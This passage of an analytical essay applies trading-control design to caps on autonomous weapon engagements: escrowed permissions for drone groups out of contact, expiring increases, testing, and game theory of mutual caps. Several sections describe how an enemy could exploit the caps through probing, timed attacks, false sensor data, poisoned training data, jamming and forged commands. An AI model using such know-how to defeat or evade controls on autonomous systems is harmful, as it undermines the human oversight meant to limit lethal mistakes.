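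But the directive does not require a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may complete. Suppose a commander authorises a group of drones to operate for one hour in a ten-kilometre square. If each attack takes two minutes and stays inside the square, the drones could make one attack or 100 without exceeding the time or area limit. Citigroup's hard blocks had a similar gap because they checked each order but not the total. The directive also mentions operational constraints, and a commander can include a cap on total attacks among them but does not have to.

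President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the date of the memorandum. IANS reported on 27 September that the Pentagon had not released the update, so the 2023 version still applied then.

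An annual review could help by catching limits that no longer suit the weapons, as a monthly review might have caught Citigroup's emergency price limit, but it is also a yearly opportunity to loosen them. The memorandum's instruction to update the directive calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not mention limits on time, area or number of engagements, so the Pentagon could keep, tighten or drop the existing ones.

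## Which design features carry over to a military cap

The Pentagon's directive limits how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may fire, but not how many times. A force that wanted to cap the number of shots as well could take much of the design from finance. Three of the features below carry over almost unchanged, and five need changes. One works for planned attacks but fails in missile defence, and one fails everywhere because nobody can undo an attack.

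| Feature of trading controls | Judgement | What is different for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the operator owns the limit | Carries over | The owner must be outside both the attacking unit and the manufacturer |
| The count includes actions under way | Carries over | A missile stays on the count even if it misses |
| Orders that stop or recall get more room | Carries over | They need no limit at all |
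| The check comes at the last point before action | Carries over with changes | It has to run on every weapon |
| A total applies as well as per-unit limits | Carries over with changes | Someone must divide the total before units lose contact |
| Raising a hard limit needs separate approval | Carries over with changes | Approvers may have only minutes |
| Temporary increases expire | Carries over with changes | The weapon itself must store the expiry time |
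| Regular tests and a named certifier | Carries over with changes | Exercises must replace the evidence of daily use |
| The system refuses to act when data are missing | Works for planned attacks, fails in missile defence | Holding fire can be the more dangerous choice |
| Reversing a position frees up the limit | Fails | An attack has no reverse |

### Forty drones and a limit that allows 80 attacks

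In a hypothetical mission, a commander sends 40 armed drones to attack military vehicles along a road. Each drone carries two missiles and may make two attacks, using one missile in each. Together they can make 80 attacks, so if the recognition software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, they could hit 80 tractors without any drone exceeding its limit. Citigroup's London desk had the same gap in its controls in 2022, when its hard blocks checked each order but not the basket as a whole.

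The commander therefore adds two limits on the whole force: a mission total of 12 engagements, and a pace of no more than three in any ten minutes. The total reduces the worst case from 80 attacks to 12. The pace limit gives people time to notice a mistake before the drones have used up the total. The fourth engagement must come at least ten minutes after the first, the seventh at least 20, and the tenth at least 30. If an observer reports the tractors after 12 minutes and the commander stops the drones at once, they will have attacked at most six times. With the total alone, they could have made all 12 attacks in the first minute.

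The software counts each missile when a drone releases it, so missiles still in the air use up permissions just as a trader's open orders use up the trader's limit. European law requires trading firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

When a firm cancels an order, the order stops counting against its trading limit. A missile should keep counting against a military cap even if it misses or an operator diverts it, because it still lands somewhere.

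Counting is harder if the cap limits something less definite than missiles, such as civilians at risk. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, have a similar difficulty with spending limits. Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs, applied trading controls to AI agents in a May 2026 essay on his site. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) works out in detail how a group of agents can share a budget without overspending it.

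In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent sets aside the most an action could cost before starting it, then settles the actual amount afterward. A drone with a cap of ten civilians at risk would likewise set aside six of the ten if the estimate for a target was two to six people.

### A check on every weapon

Knight Capital's router showed that a limit has to come after the last component that can multiply actions. On these drones, that component is the missile release mechanism. A broker can send all its orders through one gateway and check them there, but the force has forty release mechanisms and needs a check at each one.

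The check also has to cover every way of firing. Zhu and Wang's budget guarantee holds only if an agent has no other route to the thing it is spending on. If a drone's maintenance mode can fire a missile without going through the cap's software, the software won't count that missile.

The drone should also record each release in permanent memory before it fires. If it loses power between the two steps, its count will be one too high, which wastes a permission. If it fired first, a power failure before it recorded the release would leave that missile out of the count, and the drone could fire one too many.

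A planning system has no release mechanism, so its last step before action is sending a target to a unit that can strike. It is harder to say whether a cap should apply at all when an officer approves each target. The UN draft would exclude such systems. ESMA, by contrast, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any of an order's terms, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader has to authorise the order. A program that only points out an opportunity doesn't count if people then carry out the trade themselves. By the same test, software that chose a target, a weapon and a time would come under a cap even if an officer approved each strike, but a map that highlighted vehicles would not. This seems the better rule for weapons, since an officer who approves one target every 90 seconds is unlikely to be checking each one thoroughly.

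Messages that stop an attack should bypass the limits. CME Group limits even cancellations, though more loosely than new orders, because cancellations also use its computers' capacity. A force of forty drones will never send enough recalls to strain its computers. It may lack radio capacity, though, so a recall should go out ahead of video and other routine traffic.

### Dividing 12 permissions among units out of contact

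An exchange always has a current count of orders because every order passes through its gateway. It can also stop orders that are still on their way. CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* describes how CME rejects every message in flight when it logs out a session that has passed a set threshold. When a drone is out of radio contact, its commander has no current count of its actions and cannot stop those already under way.

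Suppose the forty drones fly in four groups of ten. The drones within a group can exchange data, but a group may lose contact with headquarters and with the other groups. If each group keeps its own copy of the mission total and all four lose contact at the start, each group can make 12 engagements, for 48 in all.

The mistake may also be hard to spot afterward. In Zhu and Wang's simplest case, two agents that have lost contact each see one unit left and spend it. When they reconnect, the combined record can show zero units left, which looks correct even though they have spent two.

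Even a brief delay between checking a limit and drawing on it can cause overspending. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, set a counter to 6,000 in a database spread across three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. Many programs then ran the counter down at the same time, each reading the value first and subtracting only if it was still positive. The counter still went past its limit, because the value could change after a program read it and before it subtracted. The overshoot grew with the number of programs.

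The solution, known as escrow, is to divide the allowance in advance. Each copy of the database gets its own share of the permitted actions, and the shares never add up to more than the total. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018), an overview of databases whose copies can change independently, credits the method to O'Neil (1986).

Balegas and colleagues used escrow to build a "bounded counter". In their example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, so 30 subtractions are permitted, divided equally among three data centres. Each data centre can use its ten without contacting the others, and the counter still cannot fall below 10. The same method can enforce an upper limit.

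For the drones, the commander gives three permissions to each group before take-off. Each group's software then tracks one figure:

**permissions left = issued + received from other groups − given to other groups − missiles released**

Each group can fire only while its count of available permissions is above zero. Only the group itself can reduce this count, so it knows about every reduction. If another group has sent it a permission that hasn't arrived yet, its count is too low, which is safe. Together, the four groups can never release more than 12 missiles, even if they all lose contact for the whole mission.

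The drawback is that some permissions go to groups that don't need them. Suppose group A finds seven vehicles, B finds one, C finds none and D finds two. If the groups can't communicate, they attack three, one, none and two. Six of the 12 permissions go unused, while four of the vehicles A found escape.

The commander could instead give each group two permissions and keep four in reserve for any group that is still in contact. The next table compares the options for these ten vehicles without the pace limit, assuming that groups in contact can pass spare permissions to each other.

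| How the force holds its 12 permissions | Vehicles attacked, all links working | Vehicles attacked, only A in contact with headquarters | Vehicles attacked, no links | Most attacks possible with no links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central count, and no firing without a link to it | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate copy of the full total in each group | 10 | 10 | 10 | 48 |
| Three for each group | 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
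| Two for each group and four in reserve | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

Separate copies perform best on this road only because there were just ten vehicles to find. They are also the only option that can exceed the cap. Keeping a reserve is better than an equal split if the busiest group is likely to stay in contact, but slightly worse if every link fails.

A better division can reduce the waste but cannot eliminate it. Zhu and Wang show that isolated units can keep acting only if each has permissions that no other unit can use. If two isolated units shared a permission, both might use it, since neither can tell whether the other already has.

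A finer division wastes more. If even the drones within a group might lose contact with each other, the commander has to give permissions to individual drones, and twelve drones would get one each. The other 28 could only search, and would carry 56 missiles they could not fire.

The pace limit of three engagements per ten minutes can't be divided equally among four groups. If each group could fire once in any ten minutes, the force could fire four times. The commander could instead fly three groups, each with four permissions and a pace of one engagement in any ten minutes. The force would then keep to both limits without any contact. But a group that found four vehicles together would need at least 30 minutes to attack them all, and most would probably have left by then.

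### Moving permissions between groups

Groups in contact can correct a bad division of permissions. In Balegas and colleagues' system, a data centre that is running low requests half the difference between its balance and that of a better-supplied one, which gives away at most half its balance in response to such a routine request. A drone group with one permission left would request one from a group with three, leaving both with two.

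With this background sharing, data centres in the tests rarely had to wait for permissions. Waits became more frequent as the total ran out, because there was less to share. A drone force would likewise depend most on its communication links near the end of its allowance.

The group giving up a permission has to deduct it before sending it. Neither group can use the permission until it arrives, so if the message is lost, the permission may become unusable but can't be used twice. A message might also arrive twice, and a group that receives "two more permissions" and then a repeat might add four. Balegas and colleagues avoid this by recording running totals. If the message instead reads "you have now received two from group C in total", a second copy changes nothing.

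A group that loses contact may still be able to use its remaining attack permissions, so replacing them can push the force over its cap. Suppose group D has two permissions left when it loses contact. After an hour, the commander assumes that the enemy has shot it down and gives two replacement permissions to group A. If D has only lost its radio, it can still fire twice, and the force could make 14 attacks, two more than its cap allows.

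Zhu and Wang give a similar example with payments. Two workers are each allowed one payment. The first makes its payment. The second sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes the payment failed and refunds the allowance. The first worker spends the refund, and then the delayed payment goes through, making three payments when only two were allowed. Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve the problem, because the controller can't tell a lost payment from a delayed one, however long it waits.

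Balegas and colleagues allow permissions to be recovered from a data centre that has failed permanently, since the other copies have a record of what it held. That is reasonable when engineers can confirm the failure. A commander can rarely be as certain about a missing drone, and the last record the other groups received may not include its final shots. Until someone has recovered the drones or confirmed what they fired, the commander should count D's two permissions as used.

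Neither system was designed for weapons. Zhu and Wang tested theirs on small mathematical models and on two database programs that they deliberately crashed at different moments. The arithmetic of dividing 12 permissions is simple enough to trust without a field trial, but a drone's software might not follow it through restarts, damaged memory and weeks of hurried updates.

### Who may raise the total

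The commander may still have a good reason to give group A two more permissions after losing contact with D. But this raises the total from 12 to 14, so the commander should request an increase rather than treat the change as a refund.

As in finance, the person who wants a higher limit should not be the one who grants it. For the drones, a headquarters above the unit that launches them could control the limit.

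Manufacturers should not control the cap either. ESMA wants firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent, and to help choose its settings. If an armed force had to wait for a manufacturer's software update to lower a cap, it might be unable to do so quickly after an accident.

Having someone other than the operator set the cap may achieve less in a military than in finance. A broker has its own money at risk when it sets a customer's limit. A headquarters wants the mission to succeed as much as the unit does, and the people most at risk from a generous limit, such as nearby civilians, have no say in it. The group that sets the cap could therefore include an operations officer, a legal adviser and someone responsible for protecting civilians and friendly aircraft.

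That group would be too slow to approve an increase during an attack. Before the mission, it could authorize a duty officer at headquarters to add up to six engagements after reviewing what the drones have hit so far. The drones would request the increase after their ninth engagement. The pace limit prevents a thirteenth engagement until ten minutes after the ninth, so the officer would have at least ten minutes to decide before the total of 12 prevents an attack that the pace limit would allow.

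If each engagement takes two minutes to assess, reviewing nine takes 18 minutes, which is too long to wait once a group has requested an increase. But three new engagements every ten minutes take only six minutes to review, so an officer can keep up by assessing each one as it happens. The officer needs the pictures to do this. A group that is out of contact can't send them, but it can't receive an increase either.

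An increase should also expire. A broker can restore an old limit on its own computers at the end of the day, but headquarters can't reset a drone it can't reach. The permission therefore has to include an expiry time from the start, such as "six more engagements until 3 p.m." A group that lost contact at 2:30 could use its share only until 3 p.m. The drone needs a clock that keeps time without an outside signal.

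Permissions that expire at 3 p.m. prevent the group from acting on old approval. But the commander still doesn't know how many the group used before then, so can't safely reissue them at 3:01.

Citigroup's emergency price limit stayed in place for more than two years because nothing ended it automatically. Even an automatic expiry can fail, since an error in a drone's clock or time zone could leave a raised cap in force hours after it should have ended.

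### When the information is missing

The drones on the road should refuse to attack if they lack information that the cap depends on. Attacks on most vehicles can wait, so the commander loses only time or an opportunity. Likewise, if a drone restarts and can't read how many missiles it has released, it should assume it has no permissions left until someone checks the count.

Refusing every time data is missing would make a force with unreliable sensors almost useless. FINRA describes a more flexible approach for brokers, in which a control that can't get one price uses another, such as the last sale or the previous day's close. Citigroup's system also used a substitute when its price feed failed, but the substitute was −1, which made a $444 billion order look like one for $58 million.

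When a weapon's software substitutes a value for missing data, the substitute should only make the cap stricter. If the latest count of people near a target is unavailable, the software could use the highest count from the past hour, but it should not use an average. If there is no count from the past hour, the drone should hold fire and request instructions.

A general rule of refusing to fire on unidentified targets would not work in missile defence, because a real missile never answers an identification query. A designer can at most narrow the range of targets a battery may engage automatically while the battery's own information is incomplete. The other limits also fit missile defence poorly, because a battery under attack can't safely stop when its permissions run out.

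### Testing the cap and signing for it

ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls before using them, after any major change to the algorithm behind them, and after any event suggesting they have failed. Firms must also show that their trading systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

FINRA recommends checking whether hard blocks trigger when an order exceeds the limit, and whether the settings would stop a mistaken order under different scenarios. The first check is not enough on its own, since Citigroup's $2 billion block triggered as designed but still let most of the mistaken orders through.

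A test of the drones' cap could use dummy missiles and include these steps:

- Present a thirteenth target and confirm that no drone fires at it.
- Cut the links between groups, give every group more targets than it has permissions, and add up the releases.
- Switch off a drone just as it fires, restart it, and compare its count with its empty missile rails.
- Send the same permission twice.
- Let an increase expire while a group is out of contact.
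- Present twice as many targets as in the busiest exercise so far.

The test should also follow at least one plausible mistake from start to finish, which Citigroup's tests never did. For example, it could follow a column of tractors mislabelled as armoured vehicles.

Trading firms can judge their limits more easily than a military can because they trade every day. ESMA expects them to record how often each limit triggers and to use the figures when they review the settings. If a limit on a busy desk hasn't triggered in a year, it may be too loose. U.S. Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets in a month of war, too few to show whether a cap was well chosen. A military would have to rely mostly on exercises and simulations, which will leave out some of what goes wrong in combat.

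Frequent software updates add to the work. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments, particularly to algorithms that use AI, can add up to a major untested change. An update to a drone's recognition software could change what the drone treats as one target, which would alter the effect of a cap that counts targets even if the cap itself stayed the same.

Finally, someone has to sign a certification more specific than the one from Knight Capital's chief executive, which covered "processes". ESMA now expects firms' self-assessments to state whether they comply with each relevant article of the European rules. Risk management staff have the main responsibility for the assessment, internal auditors review it where the firm has them, and senior management approves it. FINRA has criticised brokers whose annual reviews didn't list the systems and thresholds they had examined.

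A certificate for the drones should therefore name the software version and list the total of 12, the pace of three in ten minutes, the division among groups and the result of each test. A new version would need a new signature. The officer who signs must have the authority to ground the drones if a test fails.

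## How an enemy changes the problem

The cap on the forty drones limits the harm from a mistake, such as recognition software misclassifying tractors as armoured vehicles. An enemy who knew about the cap would look for ways to exploit it. Trading controls offer some guidance here because traders also attack one another's programs and exploit one another's limits, and several of their methods have close military equivalents.

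### How traders attack one another

In quote stuffing, a trader sends and cancels so many orders that the exchange or rival programs slow down. *Quote Stuffing* found at least one sudden burst of quoting in over 74 percent of U.S. exchange-listed securities during 2010. Shares became harder and more expensive to trade during these bursts, and their prices swung more. A burst doesn't show why traders sent the orders, though. Hasbrouck's *High-Frequency Quoting* examined quotes over periods as short as 50 milliseconds and found that ordinary competition, in which traders repeatedly outbid one another and then pull back, was a more likely source of rapid swings than stuffing or spoofing.

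Spoofing, or placing fake orders to mislead other traders, can be profitable even on a small trade. Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 contracts cheaply. The trader offers 500 for sale just above the market price, and other traders' programs respond to the apparent heavy selling by lowering their prices. The trader then buys the 10 contracts and cancels the offer to sell 500. The CFTC wrote in May 2013 guidance that a single instance can break the law, but only if the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. Investigators therefore have to determine whether the trader planned the cancellation from the start or decided on it later.

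A trader's own limits can also make it a target. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when a large trader has to sell and its rivals know it. The trader may have to repay a lender, or a risk rule may require it to sell once the price falls to a certain level. The rivals sell at the same time, which pushes the price down further, and then buy back cheaply.

Suppose a share costs $100 and the price falls by one cent for every share sold. A fund that sold 1,000 shares alone would push the price down to $90 and receive $95,000. If a rival sells 1,000 shares at the same pace, the price falls to $80 and the fund receives only $90,000. The rival also receives $90,000, then buys its shares back for $85,000 as the price recovers to $90, gaining the $5,000 that the fund lost.

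The rival can even create the emergency that triggers a safeguard. In a bear raid, traders sell a share to push its price down to the point where lenders protect themselves by forcing other investors to sell.

### How a nearby halt can speed up a fall

Even a circuit breaker that nobody attacks can change how traders behave before it trips. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a breaker to one without. In the market with the breaker, the price swung more sharply as it approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that investors can't sell during a halt, so shares become riskier to hold as one approaches, and some investors sell early.

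The researchers also examined trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the share-index future at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Prices became more volatile as the market neared a threshold, most steeply close to it. This fits the model, but markets usually approach a threshold because of bad news, which would increase volatility anyway. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that tripped at a 5 percent fall. It tripped on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it.

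In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price falls less far if trading stops and everyone then submits orders to a single auction, because predators can't sell step by step on the way down. The two results are compatible, because the prospect of a halt can speed up a fall even if the halt itself limits how far the price drops.

The essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes pausing military AI when a conflict escalates too fast. A pause that bound both armies could create a magnet effect, because commanders on either side who saw it coming would have a reason to launch planned strikes before it began.

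A cap that binds only one side can create a similar rush. If several drone groups share one total, a group's commander might approve a doubtful target before another group uses the last permission. Dividing the permissions among the groups in advance removes that incentive. An expiry time can bring it back, because a commander whose extra permissions end at 3 p.m. may want to use them before then.

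### What markets have and battlefields lack

An exchange can make rules for all its traders, including adversarial ones, but an army can't throttle the drones its enemy sends. *New CME Rule 575 on Disruptive Trading Practices* (Mannon and Kuchera, 2014) describes the rule against spoofing and quote stuffing that CME adopted in September 2014, which applies to everyone who trades on its exchanges. CME's throttle also limits quote stuffing without anyone having to prove a motive.

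Exchanges also keep records that identify who sent each order, so regulators can punish traders years later. One New York trader allegedly spoofed about 50 times between January and September 2019, mostly in Treasury bond futures, according to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reported that he settled in May 2026 for $200,000 and a one-month trading ban, without admitting or denying the allegations. A small penalty more than six years later is a weak deterrent, but the records still let investigators trace the orders to a person.

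An army may not know who attacked it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how a third country could hack one side's autonomous weapon during a limited war and use it to strike new targets. The victim would have little time to work out who was responsible before deciding whether to retaliate. A law against such an attack would not deter an attacker who expected to stay hidden.

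The stakes are also different. A firm can replace money lost in trading, or the culprit can repay it, but nobody can bring back an aircraft crew that has been killed.

Even aggressive traders need the market to keep working, because they want other traders to return the next day and a crisis they start may spread to them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that a trader who expects to be the predator may become prey. Enemies in a war may share an interest in avoiding nuclear escalation, but each side is also trying to destroy the other's ability to fight. A capped army therefore can't expect its enemy to avoid exploiting the cap's weak points.

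### Probing for the limit

Keeping a limit secret may not hide it for long. *Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, compares trading pauses in individual shares on two exchanges. Madrid published the price moves that would trigger a pause, while Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic exchange in Germany, kept them secret. The secrecy made no difference to how well the pauses worked, and the paper suggests that traders could estimate the hidden thresholds from records of each trade.

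An enemy could send cheap drones toward an air-defence battery that is allowed three engagements in any ten minutes. If the battery repeatedly fired at three drones and ignored the fourth, the enemy could guess the rule.

Probing a weapon is harder than probing an exchange, however, because an exchange announces each pause. A battery that stops firing might have reached its cap, run out of missiles, suffered a fault or held fire to save ammunition. If the cap is set well above normal use, the battery will also rarely reach it, so the enemy will have few chances to observe it.

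Randomness can help hide part of a limit. According to Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms*, Xetra's pauses generally end at a random moment after a minimum time. A battery could likewise wait a random 10 to 15 minutes after its first shot before being allowed to fire a fourth. The enemy wouldn't know exactly when the wait would end, but could still count on no fourth shot in the first ten minutes.

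### Timing an attack to the cap

Traders in China seem to exploit a published price limit by timing their trades around it. In Shenzhen, most shares could rise by at most 10 percent in a day, a limit meant to calm the market. *Daily price limits and destructive market behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used account records to show that large investors tended to buy on the day a share hit this limit and sell the next day. According to an article from CUHK Business School, 83.6 percent of large buyers tended to sell the next day. The more large investors bought on the first day, the more the price later fell back.

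A military pace limit creates a gap that an enemy can predict. Suppose the enemy knows that the forty drones may attack only three times in any ten minutes. It sends three old trucks down the road and keeps a column of armoured vehicles waiting behind them. If the drones hit all three trucks within a minute, the column has nine minutes to pass. At 30 kilometres an hour, it can cover 4.5 kilometres before the drones may fire again. An enemy attacking a capped defence can also launch more missiles and drones than the defence is allowed to engage.

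An officer at headquarters could approve a fourth attack on the column, so the enemy would try to jam the link between headquarters and the drones before sending the trucks. The commander could also tell the drones to reserve one of the three permissions for armoured vehicles. This would work only if the drones could tell a truck from a tank, and the enemy might disguise one as the other.

### False data that triggers a cap

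How easily an enemy can trigger a cap depends on what the cap counts. A drone's count of the missiles it launches is hard to falsify without access to the drone. A cap on civilians at risk is easier to manipulate because the count depends on what the drone's sensors detect.

Suppose a drone may put no more than ten civilians at risk during a mission. If the enemy surrounds each vehicle with dummies that the software counts as six civilians, the drone can attack only one vehicle. Horowitz and colleagues warn that false data can make image-recognition networks misidentify objects with high confidence, and that tampering with training data can make a system learn the wrong thing. They knew of no complete solution in 2019.

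Rules that prevent accidents can also help the enemy. If a drone holds fire whenever it lacks an estimate of nearby civilians, the enemy can protect its vehicles by blinding the drone's camera with smoke or a laser. This is a reason to use more than one kind of sensor, but not a good reason to let the drone attack without an estimate, because the enemy may not have caused the blindness and there may be civilians near the target.

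A circuit breaker tied to an index of escalation would be even more open to deception, because the index would depend on reports about both armies. A losing side could fake a new front to force a pause, then use the time to bring up reinforcements. This would resemble spoofing, in which a trader places orders he plans to cancel and profits from how others react to them.

But deception also makes a cap more valuable. If the enemy tricks the drones into attacking a friendly column, the mission total limits them to 12 attacks instead of 80. The same limit holds if the enemy takes control of the drones by radio, provided the enemy can't tamper with the software that counts releases.

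### Jammed links and forged orders

A stop command needs a working link, and an enemy can jam that link or try to use it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that neither encryption nor an automatic return home guarantees control. They cite a U.S. RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011, which gave Iran access to its technology.

Russia was reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead. At its reported top speed, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia couldn't recall it, Russia and the United States might agree to end a war while the torpedo was still on its way. A recall system would let Russia stop it, but would also give an enemy something to hack. Radio works poorly underwater, so even a genuine recall might not arrive.

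A weapon that can't receive messages is harder to hack, but its operators can't recall it after launch. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an enemy could still plant malicious code in it through the software that ground crews use for maintenance.

Digital signatures, which let a weapon check who sent a command, would prevent most simple forgeries. Each command also needs a number, so that the enemy can't record a genuine stop order and broadcast it again later. Each drone should have its own secret keys, because if they all share the same ones, the enemy can capture one drone and learn how to command the rest. None of these measures prevents jamming.

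In finance, kill switches are easy to reach because a mistaken stop usually costs little. On a battlefield, the enemy can impersonate any person or radio with the authority to stop a battery from firing, so each one added increases the risk of a forged order. An army could let many people stop a search for targets, where a forged order would cause some delay, but let only a few stop a missile defence.

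Jamming also blocks renewals of a unit's cap, so it gives the enemy some control over when the unit runs out of permitted actions. A commander who expected jamming would set a higher cap beforehand, which would also allow more mistakes.

### Whether to publish the cap

An army that publishes its cap tells the enemy when its weapons will stop. If it keeps the cap secret, other countries have no reason to feel safer, because they can't distinguish a capped force from an uncapped one.

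Exchanges face a milder version of this choice. In April 2025 ESMA published responses to its proposals on what European venues should reveal about their circuit breakers. Several respondents feared that detailed information about when breakers trip could help manipulators. Some wanted permission to publish a range for certain price limits instead of the exact settings.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen similarly conclude that a large fund is safer if it discloses its holdings only in general terms or after a delay. But a fund that announces a sale may get a better price if rivals have enough spare money to compete for its shares. If they don't, the announcement gives them a reason to sell first.

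Whether to publish a military cap should depend on its purpose. A cap meant to protect an army from its own software works just as well in secret, though the army's lawyers and its government need to know the number. A cap meant to reassure an opponent has to be public, or at least known to that opponent.

An army could combine a public limit with lower, secret ones. It might announce that none of its drone forces will make more than 200 attacks in a day without a new order, while secretly limiting most missions to 12. An enemy would learn little from the public limit about when a particular mission would stop. The announcement would reassure others only about very large runaway operations, and only if they believed it.

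### When a one-sided cap pays

Whether an army should cap its own weapons when its enemy does not depends on a simple comparison. A one-sided cap pays if:

**chance of a runaway it would stop × cost of that runaway > expected loss from acting more slowly**

All three figures must cover the same period, such as a year. If there is a 2 percent chance of a runaway that the cap would stop, and the runaway would cause a loss of 100 in some common unit, the cap prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2.

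If acting more slowly causes an expected loss of 1, the cap leaves the army better off by 1. This might describe drones that search a road for vehicles, where a delay usually means a missed target. If the expected loss from acting more slowly is 5, the cap leaves the army worse off by 3. This might describe a missile battery that has to stop during an attack. If a runaway causes a loss of 100, its chance would have to exceed 1 percent to justify the cap on the drones and 5 percent for the battery.

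The cap's benefit is only the harm it prevents. If it stopped a runaway halfway, it would save 1 instead of 2, and the army would only break even on the drones. A cap would prevent almost none of the harm from a battery whose first mistaken shot destroys an airliner.

An enemy can make a runaway more likely by hacking weapons or feeding them false data, and can make slowness more harmful by timing attacks to the cap. If the chance of a runaway rises from 2 to 4 percent and the loss from slowness rises from 1 to 2, the cap on the drones is still worthwhile, because it prevents an expected loss of 4.

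The comparison depends on accurate figures, and nobody has seen enough runaway weapons to estimate how often they occur. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 percent, the cap would prevent an expected loss of between 0.5 and 8. That range includes both 1 and 5, so the answer in both examples would be uncertain. The formula is most useful when the loss from slowness is clearly very low or very high.

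### When both sides have a cap

The result changes if both armies adopt the cap and can check on each other. Suppose armies A and B both face the less favourable case, in which an army that caps only itself loses 5 from being slower. A runaway in either army has a 2 percent chance of happening and would mean a loss of 100 for A, because it could draw both into a larger war. When both are capped, neither is much faster than the other, so A's loss from slowness falls from 5 to 1. When only B is capped, A gains 5 from being faster.

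| Army with a cap | Expected runaway losses A avoids | Effect of speed on A | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Both | 4 | −1 | +3 |
| Only B | 2 | +5 | +7 |

A mutual cap turns A's loss of 3 into a gain of 3. Horowitz and colleagues describe the same pattern for faster automation, which might help a country if no other has it, by strengthening deterrence and giving its leaders more time, but could harm everyone if both sides react at machine speed.

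The table also shows why a promise is not enough. If B keeps its cap, A can raise its own result from 3 to 7 by secretly removing its cap, and B has the same incentive. If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B will cheat for the whole period, A's expected result from keeping its cap is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, which is still better than no caps. Above a 50 percent chance, A would do better to abandon the arrangement.

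Inspectors can reduce the temptation to cheat by catching cheats early. Suppose B drops its cap as soon as it discovers that A has cheated, and both armies then get zero for the rest of the period. A gains from cheating only if it goes undetected for more than three-sevenths of the period, or about 156 days in a year. This assumes that the advantage of speed is spread evenly over the year. If most of that advantage comes on the first day of a war, A could comply until that day, and an inspection the following week would be too late.

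### What an inspector could check

Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. Nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. A drone that carries only two missiles can't fire a third, whatever its software allows. An agreement could therefore limit the number of armed drones near a border, or the number of missiles each one carries.

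Limits of this kind are crude. A cap on the number of missiles doesn't limit how fast they are fired, so the forty drones could still fire everything they carry within a minute. Small drones are also easy to hide, and an army can bring up more during a war.

Software could provide some evidence by keeping a signed record of every release and renewal for each weapon. Inspectors could compare these records with missile stocks and visible damage to establish afterwards whether there had been 12 attacks or 80. But the army being inspected would own the records and could claim that some had been lost in the fighting. Few governments would share them during a war, because the records would also show where the weapons had been and what they had missed.

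An opponent would therefore have to rely heavily on what it could observe directly. It might count attacks and object when the number exceeded the published ceiling. The count would be rough, so a very high ceiling would be easier to check than a low one. An observer who misses a fifth of attacks would still notice that 1,000 in a day exceeded a ceiling of 200, but couldn't reliably tell 12 from 14.

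### Whether speed makes caps untenable

The case against caps is that a slower army may lose before the caps do any good. Horowitz and colleagues expect faster decisions by individual weapons to speed up the whole force. They also argue that countries will accept riskier automation if they fear that an enemy could destroy their nuclear weapons before they could respond. A government with that fear might consider even a small delay unacceptable. If defeat meant a loss of 1,000, and a cap raised the chance of defeat by 1 percentage point, the expected loss from the cap would be 10, five times the benefit in the earlier example.

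Part of this argument assumes that a cap slows every action. But a cap on totals has no effect until the force reaches it, so it can be set high and still stop a system that is far out of control. Even a very high limit would have prevented nearly all of Knight Capital's loss. If a drone force normally makes 40 attacks a day, a cap of 80 would rarely delay it but would stop software from making 1,000.

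One weakness of the comparison with Knight is that the first hours of a war may be unlike any normal day. A force that usually makes 40 attacks a day might need to make 400, and the enemy would choose the day. A generous cap also does little to contain weapons that can cause a disaster with one shot. Both problems are worst in missile defence, where the argument from speed is strongest.

However, speed has its own dangers. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a country that fears a sudden defeat may turn to nuclear weapons sooner. An army that can win very quickly may provoke the escalation it most wants to avoid. A public cap that made sudden defeat seem less likely could benefit the army that adopted it, even if the enemy adopted nothing. But the enemy would have to believe the cap was real, which again requires some way to check it.

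The argument from speed is weakest for systems that choose targets for planned attacks. These targets are often buildings or depots that will still be there in an hour, and a mistake can spread to hundreds of strikes. A 20-minute delay for review is a minor disadvantage in most of these attacks, but it could be more serious if the target were a mobile missile launcher, which might move or fire in the meantime.

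A government under attack might still remove any cap that seemed to hinder its defense. It would be less likely to do so if it had already approved a higher wartime limit, such as 400 attacks a day, that headquarters could activate with a single order. If the only choice when a war starts is between 80 attacks a day and no limit, commanders will probably ask for no limit.
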